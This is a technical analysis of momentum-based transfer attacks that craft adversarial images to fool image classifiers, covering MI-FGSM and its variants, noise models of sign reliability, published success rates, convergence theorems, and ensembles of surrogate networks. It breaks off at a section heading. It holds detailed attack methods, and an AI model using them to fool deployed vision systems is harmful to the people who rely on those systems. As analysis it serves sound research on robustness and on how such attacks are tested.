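$$P(\text{wrong after } T \text{ steps}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{T}\,|m|}{s}\right)$$

The table gives the chance of a wrong sign in percent.

| Ratio of m to s | 1 gradient | 2 gradients | 5 gradients | 10 gradients |
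|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 24.0 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 46.0 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

Momentum helps most at pixels of moderate strength. At a ratio of 0.5, the error falls from 31% to 5.7%, but at 0.1 it only falls from 46% to 38%. Reaching 5.7% there would take 250 gradients.

MI-FGSM takes a step at every iteration, even before it has added up many gradients. Its first step is no more reliable than a step of I-FGSM, and the chance of a wrong step falls only gradually after that. At a ratio of 0.5, MI-FGSM takes an average of 1.4 wrong steps out of ten, compared with 3.1 for I-FGSM. With steps of 1.6 levels, MI-FGSM moves the pixel a net 11.4 levels in the right direction on average, while I-FGSM moves it 6.1.

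The result does not depend much on the noise being Gaussian. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives an upper limit on the probability of a wrong sign for any symmetric noise with a single peak. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the limit is 36% for one gradient and 8.9% for the sum of ten.

A decay factor below 1 gives older gradients less weight, so less of the noise cancels. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) derives the long-run effect for a moving average of gradients, whose noise variance is $(1-\mu)/(1+\mu)$ times that of a single gradient. MI-FGSM's buffer differs from that average only by a constant factor, which does not affect the sign. With $\mu = 0.5$, the buffer is never better than a plain sum of three gradients. With $\mu = 0.9$ it eventually matches a sum of 19, but a ten-step attack stops well before that. After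 ten steps the same model gives:

| Decay factor μ | Equivalent number of equally weighted gradients | Wrong signs at a ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.7% |
| 1.2 | 7.9 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 19% |

Equal weights cancel the noise best, so the best decay factor in this model is 1. Above 1, the oldest gradients have the most weight, and a buffer with $\mu = 2$ is as unreliable as one with $\mu = 0.5$ because it has the same relative weights in reverse order.

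### Where the assumptions fail

Successive gradients come from nearby images on the same network, so their errors can be correlated. If the noise in every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.2, ten gradients would reduce noise only as much as 3.6 independent ones, and at a ratio of 0.5 the sign would be wrong 17% of the time instead of 5.7%. Negative correlation would make errors cancel faster than the formula assumes. The noise also depends on the buffer, because the buffer affects where the attack computes the next gradient.

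The mean isn't constant either. If a pixel passes the value at which the loss peaks, its gradient changes sign, but the buffer still holds the old gradients. Suppose the pixel's gradient is +1 for ten steps and −1 from then on. The buffer needs ten more steps to return to zero with $\mu = 1$, but with $\mu = 0.9$ it turns negative on the fifth step after the change.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, compared the raw gradients from different iterations and found cosine similarities close to zero. In the model, if every pixel had the same signal-to-noise ratio $r$, the cosine between two gradients would be about $r^2/(1 + r^2)$, which is 0.2 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.01 for $r = 0.1$. The near-zero similarities therefore suggest that most pixels are closer to the bottom row of the first table, where adding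 up ten gradients improves the sign only slightly. A slight improvement at hundreds of thousands of pixels could still matter to the attack as a whole.

Another limit remains however many steps the attack takes. The model's "right" sign is the sign of the surrogate's average gradient along the path, which may differ from the sign of the held-out target's gradient. Adding gradients cancels what changes from step to step, but it accumulates any peculiarity of the surrogate that is present in all ten gradients.

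### The original results

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that all of their networks classified correctly, with $\epsilon = 16$, ten steps and $\mu = 1$. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for examples made on Inception v3. The last three networks were adversarially trained on examples from several models.

| Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
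| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, trained with 3 models | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, trained with 4 models | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

MI-FGSM matched I-FGSM's perfect success rate on the surrogate and transferred better than FGSM. The other three surrogates gave similar results. Across all twelve pairs of ordinary networks, the average transfer rate was 28.6% for FGSM, 24.2% for I-FGSM and 52.4% for MI-FGSM. Momentum at least doubled I-FGSM's rate in ten of the twelve pairs. The adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool, and no single surrogate produced examples that fooled any of them more than 26.1% of the time.

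When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They also varied $\mu$ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1. On each held-out network, the success rate rose to a single peak near $\mu = 1$ and then fell, as the noise model predicts.

Momentum also helped in later experiments on other networks. Tao and colleagues used ResNet-34 as the surrogate, with half the budget (8/255) and ten steps. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception v3, from 10.3% to 23.4% on Inception-ResNet v2, and from 8.6% to 17.4% on ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

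How much momentum helps depends heavily on the settings. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, made adversarial examples from 10,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and tested them on other convolutional networks and on transformers. Transfer was best with a decay factor of 1.0 or 1.2. With the usual ten steps of 1.6, the average success rate was 36.1% for I-FGSM and 55.6% for MI-FGSM. With the best settings for each attack, the rates were 51.6% and 56.7%.

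Tuning thus shrinks the advantage of momentum from 19.5 points to 5.1. I-FGSM gained so much from tuning because ten steps is too many for it. In these tests, it transferred worse the more steps it took, and one-step FGSM transferred better than ten-step I-FGSM. Much of momentum's advantage in the standard comparison comes from preventing the damage that extra steps do to I-FGSM. This is still useful because an attacker who cannot test on the target does not know how many steps to take, and MI-FGSM is less sensitive to that number.

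### Steadier steps prove less than they seem to

Dong and colleagues supported their explanation by measuring the cosine similarity between successive perturbations in attacks on Inception v3. The average similarity over 1,000 images was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM, and they concluded that momentum stabilises the direction of the update.

Momentum makes successive steps more alike, but it would do so even if the gradients were pure noise, because successive buffers share all but one of their gradients. If the gradients were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between successive buffers with $\mu = 1$ would be about $\sqrt{t/(t+1)}$, which is 0.71 for the first two buffers and 0.95 for the last two of ten. The cosine between the sign steps would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, while for I-FGSM it would stay at zero. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*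 (2022) describes momentum as adding "temporal correlation" to the gradient, which is accurate because the attack itself creates the correlation.

The same caution applies to an observation by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They found that the buffers became much more similar after a few iterations and took this as a sign that the gradients were reaching common directions. The cosine similarity between the first and third buffers was nearly 0.3 lower than that between the eighth and tenth. They call this gradient elimination and blame it for inaccurate early steps. The early steps probably are less accurate, as the noise model also implies, but unrelated gradients would produce the same pattern, with cosines of 0.58 and 0.89, a gap of 0.32.

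Transfer rates and the peak in success near $\mu = 1$ are better evidence than steady steps that the buffer's signs are more reliable. Raising the decay factor past this peak makes the steps steadier still, because the first gradient increasingly decides every later sign. Success falls, however, so steadiness alone is not enough.

### Larger perturbations

When steps rarely reverse direction, a pixel's value moves further from the original, and the larger change to the image might by itself improve transfer. Dong and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, noting that steadier updates increase the perturbation's Euclidean length.

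Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues measured the average absolute change per pixel in their targeted attacks on three surrogates at once, with $\epsilon = 16$ and ten steps of 1.6. It was about 3.2 for I-FGSM and 9.8 for MI-FGSM, so momentum tripled the change within the same budget. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, momentum also made the change more visible as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which rose from 11.7 to 30.3. This distance compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

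Two calculations, not measurements from these papers, help interpret the pixel changes. If every sign were a coin toss, ten steps of 1.6 would move a pixel by 3.9 on average. I-FGSM's average is lower, at 3.2, so its signs seem to oscillate, with a step up tending to follow a step down. If each sign depended only on the one before it, the signs would have to reverse about 60% of the time to produce that average. Wiyatno and colleagues say that one purpose of momentum is to prevent strong oscillation, which is consistent with these figures.

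The baseline for MI-FGSM is a buffer that adds up random gradients. A running sum tends to stay on one side of zero for long stretches, so even random gradients move the pixel by 10.7 on average. The measured change for MI-FGSM is slightly smaller, at 9.8, so its large pixel changes are not evidence that its signs are right.

Larger pixel changes also cannot fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16, further than MI-FGSM does, but it transferred only about half as often in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues proposed a sign-free update that moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. It changed pixels by only 3.8 on average but transferred better than MI-FGSM.

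Proportional steps also give a perturbation with a smaller Euclidean length than MI-FGSM's, even if they concentrate the change in a few pixels. With an average change of 3.8 and a maximum of 16, the root-mean-square change is at most $\sqrt{16 \times 3.8} = 7.8$, while for MI-FGSM it is at least 9.8.

Size may still explain part of the difference between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, since momentum changes both the size and the reliability of the steps. Another experiment by Dong and colleagues doesn't separate the two effects, even though it fixed the length of each step. They repeated the attacks with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, taking steps of length $\epsilon/T$ in the direction of the buffer. When attacks made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 39.9% to 67.6%. But ten such steps reach the limit only if they all point the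 same way. If they were perpendicular to one another, they would reach only 32% of it. The version with momentum therefore probably still made the larger change.

The Euclidean experiment shows that momentum must do more than make up for the sign step's unreliable treatment of weak pixels, which is the explanation that Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues favour. This attack takes no sign, and weak pixels hardly move, but momentum still helps a great deal. If size is not the reason it helps, the most likely reason is that the summed gradient is a less noisy direction overall, whether or not the attack then reduces it to signs.

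### Escape from poor maxima

According to Dong and colleagues, momentum helps mainly because it carries the image past poor local maxima of the loss. I-FGSM follows only the current gradient and stops making progress at the first peak it reaches, while an attack with momentum can continue through a short stretch where the gradient points back.

"Poor" here cannot simply mean that the surrogate's loss is low, because I-FGSM already fools its surrogate on nearly every image. Momentum can also make an attack less successful on the surrogates while making it more successful on a held-out network. In the targeted experiments by Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues with input diversity and translation, momentum lowered the average success rate on the three surrogates from 79.1% to 76.4%, while nearly doubling it on the held-out network. With eight surrogates, some of them adversarially trained, success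 on the surrogates fell from 43.9% to 36.1%, although success on the held-out network rose.

Dong and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that an iterative attack can get stuck in a small region near the image where the surrogate makes an error that other networks do not share. Such regions may exist because the decision boundaries of two networks are similar but not identical. The resulting example fools the surrogate but not other networks. This explanation fits the transfer results, but steadier updates and higher success rates are only indirect evidence for it. A direct test would check whether I-FGSM ends in regions peculiar to the surrogate more often than the momentum attack does.

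This explanation overlaps with the one about reliable signs. If the surrogate's loss is a smooth slope shared with other networks plus many small bumps of its own, the bumps cause both the gradient noise and the poor maxima. Adding up gradients along the path averages over the bumps, which can be described as either estimating the slope better or escaping the bumps.

### When the past outweighs the present

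Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues object that MI-FGSM becomes too dependent on old gradients. With $\mu = 1$, every normalised gradient has the same weight, so the current one makes up $1/t$ of the total weight at step $t$, or 10% at the tenth step. A decay factor below 1 keeps this share from shrinking towards zero. With $\mu = 0.9$, it is 15% at the tenth step and never drops below 10%.

The $1/t$ figure somewhat overstates the problem in a short attack. Gradients that have little in common partly cancel in the buffer, so its length grows roughly as $\sqrt{t}$. At the tenth step the current gradient is still about 32% as long as the buffer, and if the gradients were unrelated, it would reverse the direction of the update for about 10% of the pixels. By the hundredth step it would do so for about 3%.

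*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, tested several momentum-based methods, including MI-FGSM, and found that 50 iterations gave worse results than 10. It attributes the decline to "overaccumulation". Resetting the buffer to zero every few iterations brought the success rate at 50 iterations close to or above the best result at 10, as one would expect if old gradients were the cause. But gradually adapting the step size had a similar effect without resetting the buffer, so stale gradients may do much of their harm through the size of the steps. Taking the sign always produces a full step, even when the buffer is out of date.

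## Variants of the momentum attack

At each step, MI-FGSM computes one gradient at the current image and adds it to a buffer that started at zero. Later attacks compute the gradient at another point, average several gradients before adding them, fill the buffer before the first step, or change the rule that converts each buffer value into a pixel's step. Most of them transfer better than MI-FGSM, but the largest gains require 10 to 20 times as many gradient computations.

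### Looking ahead

NI-FGSM adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient, an optimisation method from 1983. The attacker can partly predict the next move, because the old buffer will be part of the new one. NI-FGSM therefore moves the image along the old buffer, computes the gradient at that predicted point, and then makes the usual update from the current image:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t^* + \alpha \mu g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\tilde{x}_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\tilde{x}_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

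If the momentum buffer is about to move the image past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the predicted point already points back toward the peak, so the correction enters the buffer one step earlier.

Taken literally, the formula gives almost no lookahead. With 268,203 entries, an L1-normalised gradient has an average absolute value of about 0.000004. At the tenth step, with $\alpha = 1.6$, the predicted point would differ from the current image by at most 0.00005 levels per pixel on average. NI-FGSM would be practically the same attack as MI-FGSM, yet the published results differ. Presumably the implementations divide by the mean absolute value instead of the L1 norm, which makes the buffer's entries 268,203 times larger without changing their signs.

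*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM with Inception v3 as the surrogate and one gradient per step for both attacks. NI-FGSM raised the success rate on a held-out ResNet-101 from 36.3% to 41.0%, but it did not help against adversarially trained networks. Tao, Long and colleagues found a smaller gain on Inception v3, from 36.8% to 38.1%, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and half the budget. When they attacked three networks at once, NI-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM on a held-out ResNet-101, with a success rate of 29.5% compared with 32.2%.

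The buffer may also be the wrong direction for looking ahead. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried a variant, PI-FGSM, that looks ahead along only the previous gradient. It reached 49.0% on ResNet-101, again with one gradient per step. They conclude that the buffer contains too much old information to predict a good point, which fits the evidence that old gradients hinder long attacks.

### Averaging over nearby points

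Enhanced momentum, or EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at several points on a line through the current image and adds their average to the buffer. The line runs along the previous average gradient:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^* + c_i \, \bar{g}_{t-1}, \, y)$$

The standard version of EMI-FGSM uses 11 evenly spaced coefficients $c_i$ from −7 to 7, so the sixth point is the current image. Momentum averages out noise across steps, and EMI-FGSM also averages the gradients at these points within each step, before taking the sign. With one point, it is the same as MI-FGSM. Transfer improved rapidly up to 11 points and only slightly after that.

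Sampling along the buffer gave considerably lower transfer than sampling along the previous gradient. Sampling random points close to the image also gave lower transfer to ordinary networks, but slightly higher transfer to adversarially trained ones.

Variance tuning, or VMI-FGSM, uses random neighbours and applies what it learns from them one step later. It adds a correction $v$ to each gradient before normalising it:

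$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + v_{t-1}}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + v_{t-1}\|_1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^* + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)$$

Each $r_i$ is uniform random noise. The "variance" $v$ is the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image, not a statistical variance. If this difference stayed the same between steps, the corrected gradient would equal the neighbourhood average, so VMI-FGSM is roughly an attack on a smoothed version of the loss.

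The usual setting is 20 neighbours with noise of up to 1.5 times the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 16$, each pixel of a neighbour can differ from the current image by up to 24 levels, so many neighbours lie outside the region allowed for the adversarial image.

### Filling the buffer before the attack

Global momentum initialisation makes the early steps of MI-FGSM more reliable by running a short trial attack first. It keeps the momentum accumulated in the trial, discards the altered image, and starts the real attack from the clean image.

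Wang, Chen and colleagues use five trial steps, each ten times the normal size. The attack takes ten normal steps of 1.6 levels, so each trial step is 16 levels, the whole budget. The first trial step is therefore FGSM. After that, a pixel at the upper limit stays there if its buffer value remains positive and returns to its original value if its buffer value turns negative. The large steps are meant to collect gradients from a wider region than the real attack visits in its first few steps.

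In the simple noise model for MI-FGSM, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, having five gradients already in the buffer lowers the chance of a wrong first step from 31% to 11% and the expected number of wrong steps out of ten from 1.4 to 0.6. However, the trial gradients come from distant images, so their signal may be somewhat different.

In experiments, most success rates on ordinary held-out networks rose by about 9 to 15 points. On adversarially trained networks, the change was small and sometimes negative. For instance, when attacks made on Inception v3 were tested on the version of it trained with three models, the success rate fell from 14.5% to 14.3%. A single trial step helped, and using more or larger steps improved the results further until the gains levelled off.

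### Gradient relevance and sign reversals

Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, change both the gradient and the step. Their attack, GRA, compares the gradient at the current image, $G$, with the average gradient $\bar{G}$ of 20 random neighbours. It calculates the cosine similarity $s$ between them and adds a weighted mixture to the buffer, after the usual normalisation:

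$$W = s \, G + (1 - s) \, \bar{G}$$

GRA gives most of the weight to the current gradient when it agrees with the neighbours' average, since it then needs little correction, and to the average when they differ. Unlike VMI-FGSM, GRA uses the neighbours of the current step. It also samples much more widely, with noise of up to 3.5 times the budget, or 56 levels at $\epsilon = 16$.

GRA's second change is to give each pixel its own step size. It multiplies a pixel's step by a factor $\eta$ below 1 each time the pixel's buffer value changes sign. With $\eta = 0.9$, a pixel whose buffer value has changed sign three times takes steps of $0.73\alpha$. The idea is that a pixel with repeated sign changes is probably close to its best value and oscillates around it because the steps are too long.

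The evidence for such frequent oscillation is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues measured an average pixel change of 10 to 11 levels for MI-FGSM and four other attacks, at $\epsilon = 16$ with ten steps. They also report that more than half of the signs still reverse at the end of an attack. If more than half reversed at every step, the average change could not exceed 8.8 levels. A much lower rate fits the measured change better. A momentum buffer of unrelated gradients moves pixels by about as much (10.7 levels), but only 25% of its signs reverse at the second step and 10% at the tenth.

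Smaller steps may still help, since some pixels may reverse often. But GRA and VMI-FGSM differ in sampling range, weighting and step rule, so the published comparison between them cannot show how much the step rule contributes.

### Gains and costs

Every comparison in the table uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, $\epsilon = 16$, ten attack steps and one surrogate model. Each row gives the success rates, in percent, of MI-FGSM and the variant from the same experiment. The VMI-FGSM and GRA results come from *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

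| Variant | Surrogate and target | Gradients per step | MI-FGSM | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-FGSM | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 1 | 44.5 | 51.9 |
| PI-FGSM | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 1 | 44.5 | 60.2 |
| Global initialisation | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 1.5 | 44.4 | 54.1 |
| EMI-FGSM | Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 11 | 44.5 | 72.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 21 | 36.3 | 56.8 |
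| GRA | ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 21 | 36.3 | 81.3 |

The figure of 1.5 for global initialisation is its 15 gradients divided by the ten real steps. VMI-FGSM and GRA each need one gradient at the current image and 20 at its neighbours.

Running MI-FGSM for more steps would not have closed these gaps, since its performance declined between 10 and 50 steps in BlackboxBench. Extra gradients seem to help more when they come from around the current image than from further along the path. A fairer baseline would give MI-FGSM as many gradients per step as the variants use, for example by averaging gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

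Computing more gradients does not always improve transfer. In the experiments by Tao, Long and colleagues with ResNet-34 and half the budget, EMI-FGSM reached 47.4% on Inception v3 with roughly half as many gradients as VMI-FGSM, which reached 48.4%. PI-FGSM gained 15.7 points over MI-FGSM in the table without extra gradients, so it offers the best trade-off between transfer and computation among these variants, although that figure comes from its inventors.

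### Why sign steps need not converge

Two recent papers from the same research group, by Tao, Long and colleagues and by Tao, Dai and colleagues, blame the sign function for another weakness. For any gradient entry other than zero, the sign is the entry divided by its absolute value, so the update of a single pixel $i$ under I-FGSM is

$$x_{t+1,i}^* = x_{t,i}^* + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t,i}) = x_{t,i}^* + \frac{\alpha}{|g_{t,i}|} \, g_{t,i}$$

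The sign update is ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size $\alpha/|g_{t,i}|$ for each pixel. Convergence proofs for gradient methods usually require step sizes that shrink over time, but this step size grows as the gradient approaches zero near a peak. The same holds for MI-FGSM, with the buffer value in place of the gradient.

Suppose the loss at one pixel is $-(x - 2)^2/2$, which peaks at 2, and the attack starts at 0 with steps of $\alpha = 1.6$. The pixel moves to 1.6, then alternates between 3.2 and 1.6 forever. The effective step size (the step divided by the magnitude of the gradient) is 0.8 at the start, 4 at 1.6 and 1.33 at 3.2. Shrinking $\alpha$ at each step would solve the problem for this pixel.

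With several pixels, shrinking $\alpha$ may not be enough. Take two pixels and the loss

$$J(x_1, x_2) = -|x_1 - x_2| - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 + x_2|$$

whose maximum is 0, at the point (0, 0). From (3, 1) the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so the sign step is (−1, 1). Once $x_1$ is below $x_2$, the gradient becomes (0.5, −1.5) and the sign step (1, −1). Neither step changes the sum of the pixels, which stays at 4. However small the steps, the attack cannot do better than (2, 2), where the loss is −2. The raw gradients would lower the sum at every step, but the sign function discards the difference between 1.5 and 0.5.

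Momentum escapes this trap because the two alternating gradients add up to (−1, −1), so the buffer eventually moves both pixels towards zero. A proof that plain sign steps can fail therefore does not show that MI-FGSM fails in the same cases. But MI-FGSM's fixed step size still prevents it from settling exactly on a peak.

### Adaptive and decaying steps

AdaMI, the attack that Tao, Long and colleagues propose, keeps MI-FGSM's buffer but divides each value by a running average of that pixel's past buffer values instead of by its current absolute value:

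$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta v_{t,i} + (1 - \beta) \, g_{t+1,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1,i}^* = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_{t,i}^* + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i} + \delta}}\right\}$$

Here $g$ is the buffer, $\beta$ controls how long past values influence the average, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0$ and $\delta$ negligible, AdaMI is the same as MI-FGSM. AdaMI compares each pixel's buffer value only with that pixel's own past values, so a pixel whose buffer value is always small still moves about as far as one whose value is large.

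MDCS-MI, from the 2026 paper, forces the multiplier of each buffer value never to increase:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left(\frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|}, \, d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1,i}^* = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_{t,i}^* + \alpha_t \, d_{t,i} \, g_{t+1,i}\right\}$$

The multiplier starts at 1. Suppose a pixel's buffer values over five steps are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4, in multiples of the average entry, and AdaMI uses $\beta = 0.5$. The pixel then takes the following steps, in units of the base step:

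| Buffer value | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AdaMI | 1.41 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| MDCS-MI | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both methods shorten the step when the buffer value falls below its earlier level. In MDCS-MI only the multiplier decays. A pixel whose buffer value keeps growing takes a full step every time.

The normalisation also affects how MDCS-MI works. With the printed L1 norm, nearly all buffer values are far below 1, so the multiplier stays at 1 and the image barely moves, which is incompatible with the reported success rates. If the code instead divides by the mean absolute value, the first step is proportional to the gradient for entries with below-average magnitude and equal to the sign step for the rest. This is very close to Cut&Norm with the threshold at the mean. Some of MDCS-MI's gain may therefore come from barely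 changing pixels with small gradients, rather than from decaying steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

Both papers prove or claim that their attack approaches the maximum of the loss at the best possible rate for general problems of this type. For MDCS-MI the result is

$$J(x^{\max}) - J(\bar{x}_T) \le O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $x^{\max}$ is the best image within the budget and $\bar{x}_T$ is the average of all the images along the path. The theorem requires a concave loss, bounded gradients, a base step that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ and a decay factor that itself shrinks over time.

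The experiments do not meet these conditions, because the attack returns the last image, not the average, and the MDCS-MI experiments use a constant base step. AdaMI's proof also has a gap. Tao, Long and colleagues write out the proof only for a version without the division by $\sqrt{v}$, and argue that known proofs extend it to the full attack. But AdaMI, like the training method Adam, uses a running average for $v$, and Tao, Dai and colleagues point out that in Adam such an average can let the effective step size increase and so break the standard proof.

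The most serious problem is the assumption that the loss is concave. A concave function bends downwards everywhere, so it has no separate peaks of different heights. Both papers defend the assumption by noting that a successful attack raises the loss within a small region, but a linear or convex function can also rise there. The assumption is usually wrong for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their logits are linear within small regions of the image space, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss is convex within each region. This is also why the gradient tends to grow as the surrogate loses confidence, whereas the slope of a concave loss along a straight line can only fall.

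Even for a concave loss, the guarantee is uninformative after ten steps. If the gradient's L1 norm never exceeds $M$, the clean image's loss is at most $M\epsilon$ below the maximum. With the constants in the MDCS-MI proof, no momentum and the most favourable base step, the bound after $T$ steps is $4M\epsilon\sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. This is tighter than $M\epsilon$ only when $T$ exceeds $16D$, or about 4.3 million steps for a 299 by 299 image. The attack may do much better than its bound, but the theorem cannot explain its success at ten steps.

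### Convergence and transfer

A convergence theorem concerns only the surrogate's loss, so its guarantee is the same whether or not the held-out target shares the surrogate's weaknesses. Better convergence could help transfer indirectly if other networks were more likely to share the higher peaks of the surrogate's loss, but that would need to be tested experimentally.

The experiments by Tao, Long and colleagues allow a direct test, because they include AdaGrad, an established method with a convergence guarantee for concave problems. AdaGrad has no momentum. It moves along the current gradient and scales each pixel by its past gradients. These are the success rates on Inception v3 with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, $\epsilon = 8/255$ and ten steps:

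| Attack | Momentum | Guarantee for a concave loss | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | no | no | 20.6 |
| AdaGrad | no | yes | 21.4 |
| MI-FGSM | yes | no | 36.8 |
| AdaMI | yes | claimed | 38.4 |
| EMI-FGSM | yes | no | 47.4 |

The methods with guarantees gain about one or two points over their sign-based counterparts. Momentum, which has no guarantee, adds about 16 points, and averaging over nearby inputs adds another 10.6.

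AdaMI has a small but fairly consistent advantage over MI-FGSM. Across six surrogates, each tested on seven held-out targets, it did better in 36 of 42 cases, and its average gain over all 42 was 1.8 points. Four of the six losses came from one surrogate, the transformer Swin-T. Tao, Long and colleagues chose $\beta$ by a search that took transfer into account, which may explain part of such a small gain. They acknowledge that AdaMI does not always improve transfer, which they compare to generalisation in machine learning, and say that factors other than optimisation also affect transfer. AdaMI also took about 14% longer to run than MI-FGSM and made the changes to the images somewhat more visible.

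MDCS-MI had a higher success rate than MI-FGSM in all 18 comparisons on ordinary networks, by 3.5 points on average at $\epsilon = 16/255$. With adversarial examples generated on ResNet-50, it raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but on the transformer PiT-B only from 23.1% to 23.3%. Its base step was two to four times as long as MI-FGSM's, and Tao, Dai and colleagues found that success rose with the base step before levelling off. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of decaying steps from that of longer ones.

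Tao, Dai and colleagues also observed that I-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. They attribute this partly to failure to converge. If that were the main cause, stronger optimisation on the surrogate should improve transfer, but in the same study it did not. AutoAttack, a collection of strong white-box attacks, fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.5% of images but transferred to Inception v3 on only 13.9%, compared with 18.5% for ten-step I-FGSM. Overfitting to the surrogate explains both results more easily, and the researchers report signs of it in their loss curves.

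Decaying step sizes can reduce transfer when the gradients are already steady. Tao, Dai and colleagues added them to MEF, an attack that seeks flat maxima of the loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate on the surrogate rose from 99.3% to 100%, but its success rate on the transformer ViT-B fell from 65.3% to 58.7%.

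## Combining several surrogates: probabilities, logits or losses

If a surrogate has a peculiarity that affects its gradient at every step, adding up gradients over several steps cannot remove it, but adding a second surrogate without that peculiarity can. An attacker with several surrogates usually averages their probabilities, their logits or their losses, and this choice determines how much each surrogate contributes to the gradient.

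### Why several surrogates should help

An image that fools several different networks probably exploits something they have in common, and an unseen network may well have it too. Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the held-out target as test data, so more surrogates should help an adversarial example generalise. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) gives the same rationale and stresses that the surrogates should be diverse.

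In a simple model of why diversity matters, each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all networks and a part of its own. If the surrogates' own parts are equally large and uncorrelated, they partly cancel, as independent noise does over successive steps, so averaging nine surrogates reduces them to a third of their original size. But if their correlation is 0.5, averaging can't reduce them below 71%, however many surrogates are used.

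Combining surrogates can make adversarial examples fool a target model much more often. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM to attack Inception v3 and fooled it on 65.6% of images with examples made on Inception v4, 69.8% with Inception-ResNet v2 and 53.6% with ResNet-152. Examples made on all three networks at once fooled it on 87.9%.

### When fooling the surrogates is not enough

The argument fails if the target differs from the surrogates in a relevant way. In another experiment by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled an ensemble of six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, on more than 99% of images, but it fooled a held-out adversarially trained network on only 23% to 40%. Targeted attacks transferred less well, even with a budget of 48, three times the usual one. They again succeeded on over 99% of images against the surrogates, but on only 11% to 18% against ordinary held-out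 networks and less than 1% against adversarially trained ones.

Architecture also affects transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9% of images and the transformer ViT on 14.5%. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) used 20 surrogates, only one of which was a vision transformer. It made a series of targeted examples for each image by varying how much weight each surrogate received. For five of six held-out classifiers, the series included a successful example for almost every image. For the sixth, the transformer ViT-L-16, the success rate rose from 18% with the first example to only 63% with the whole series.

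### Three places to average

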